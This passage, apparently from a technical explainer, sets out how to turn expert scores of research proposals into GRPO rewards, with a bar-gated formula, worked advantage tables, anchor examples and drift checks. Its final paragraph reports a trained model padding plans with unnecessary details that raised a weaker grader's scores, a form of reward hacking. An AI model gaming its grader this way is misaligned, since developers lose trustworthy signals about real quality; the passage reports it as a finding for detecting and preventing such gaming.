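The lowest level works as a gate. Suppose the expert scores a reference proposal at 8, which puts the cut-off at about 5.9. All four proposals in the poor group then get 0, and GRPO reinforces none of them. The mixed group gets 0, 0, 0 and 1. The good group gets 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which still favours the 8 and the 9 over the 7s.

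Xie and colleagues add a smaller reward for accurate citations, multiplied by the main reward, so good citations can't make up for a failed report. Above the cut-off, however, GRPO compares responses with each other as usual. If a developer wanted proposals at least as good as the reference, scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7 would all be failures, but the 7 would still get an advantage of +1.73.

Reinforcement learning with this reward clearly improved the agent's reports, but no experiment compared the final design with another workable one. The design also depends on the quality of the references. Goel and colleagues had a language model summarise each paper's own solution, and those summaries met only 24.1% of the requirements. The 4-billion-parameter model they trained met 29.7%. Matching a weak reference would be little evidence of quality, so someone has to check the references against the required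 standard before training starts.

### A procedure for expert ratings

A developer with access to an expert can combine the absolute judgement with the ranking. Researchers have tested some parts of the following procedure, but nobody in the work described here has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix the bar with anchor examples | Worded scales tested in evaluation; anchor examples are inference |
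| Record an absolute score beside the ranking | Absolute scores and preferences collected together in evaluation; using both in training is inference |
| Rank only above the bar | Tested in mathematics, where a program set the bar; with an expert's bar it is inference |
| Re-score old samples to detect drift | Inference |
| Check new samples with a second grader | Tested |

**Anchor examples can keep the bar fixed.** The developer should describe in words what each score means, as Goel and colleagues did, and choose a few real proposals to illustrate the scores near the bar. Several experts should score the candidates independently, and the developer should keep only those they agree on. Examples of a 5 and a 6 are the most useful because the pass/fail line falls between them.

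**The expert should record an absolute score as well as a ranking.** They should first score each proposal against the anchors, without knowing which model version wrote it, and then rank the group. If they rank first, they might give the winner of a poor group a 6 just for being the best of the four.

**Rank only above the bar.** Every failing proposal gets the same reward, and the ranking separates only those that pass. One simple version is

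$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the score is below the bar} \\ 1 + \tfrac12 w_i & \text{if it is at or above the bar,} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is now the share of the other *passing* proposals that this one beats, with a tie counting as half, or zero if no other passes. The developer subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Scores | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
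| 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | all 0 |
| 2, 2, 3, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| 2, 2, 7, 9 | 0, 0, 1, 1.5 | −0.63, −0.63, +0.38, +0.88 |
| 7, 7, 8, 9 | 1.08, 1.08, 1.33, 1.5 | −0.17, −0.17, +0.08, +0.25 |

No unacceptable proposal can get a positive advantage, and the only acceptable proposal in a group gets a larger advantage than the best of four acceptable ones. The closest tested precedent is *PAPO*, which ranks reasoning only among correct answers in mathematics. If most groups give no training signal, the experiments in PaperGym suggest improving the model by other means before starting GRPO.

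Experts can't score every plan. At the pace in Goel and colleagues' study, scoring a batch of 64 prompts with eight plans each would take about 192 hours, nearly as long as the study's whole evaluation. Experts would have to score a subset and leave the rest to a model judge. Because model judges can be much stricter than experts, the judge's passing score should be the one that best reproduces the experts' passes and failures.

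**Re-score old samples.** An expert who reads hundreds of proposals that keep improving may slowly change what counts as a 6. To detect this, the developer can mix unmarked old proposals into each new batch and compare their new scores with the originals. If two scorings of the same proposal typically differ by about a point, the average change over 40 proposals is accurate to about 0.16 points, so a shift of half a point would be detectable. The developer can then return to the anchors and re-score the recent batches.

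**A second grader can check new samples.** Old proposals can't reveal a trick the model learned only recently. In the run by Goel and colleagues, the training grader was frozen and its scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model that had helped select the training data but didn't supply the rewards. The plans had started to include unnecessary details that seemed to raise the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues kept the version from step 100.
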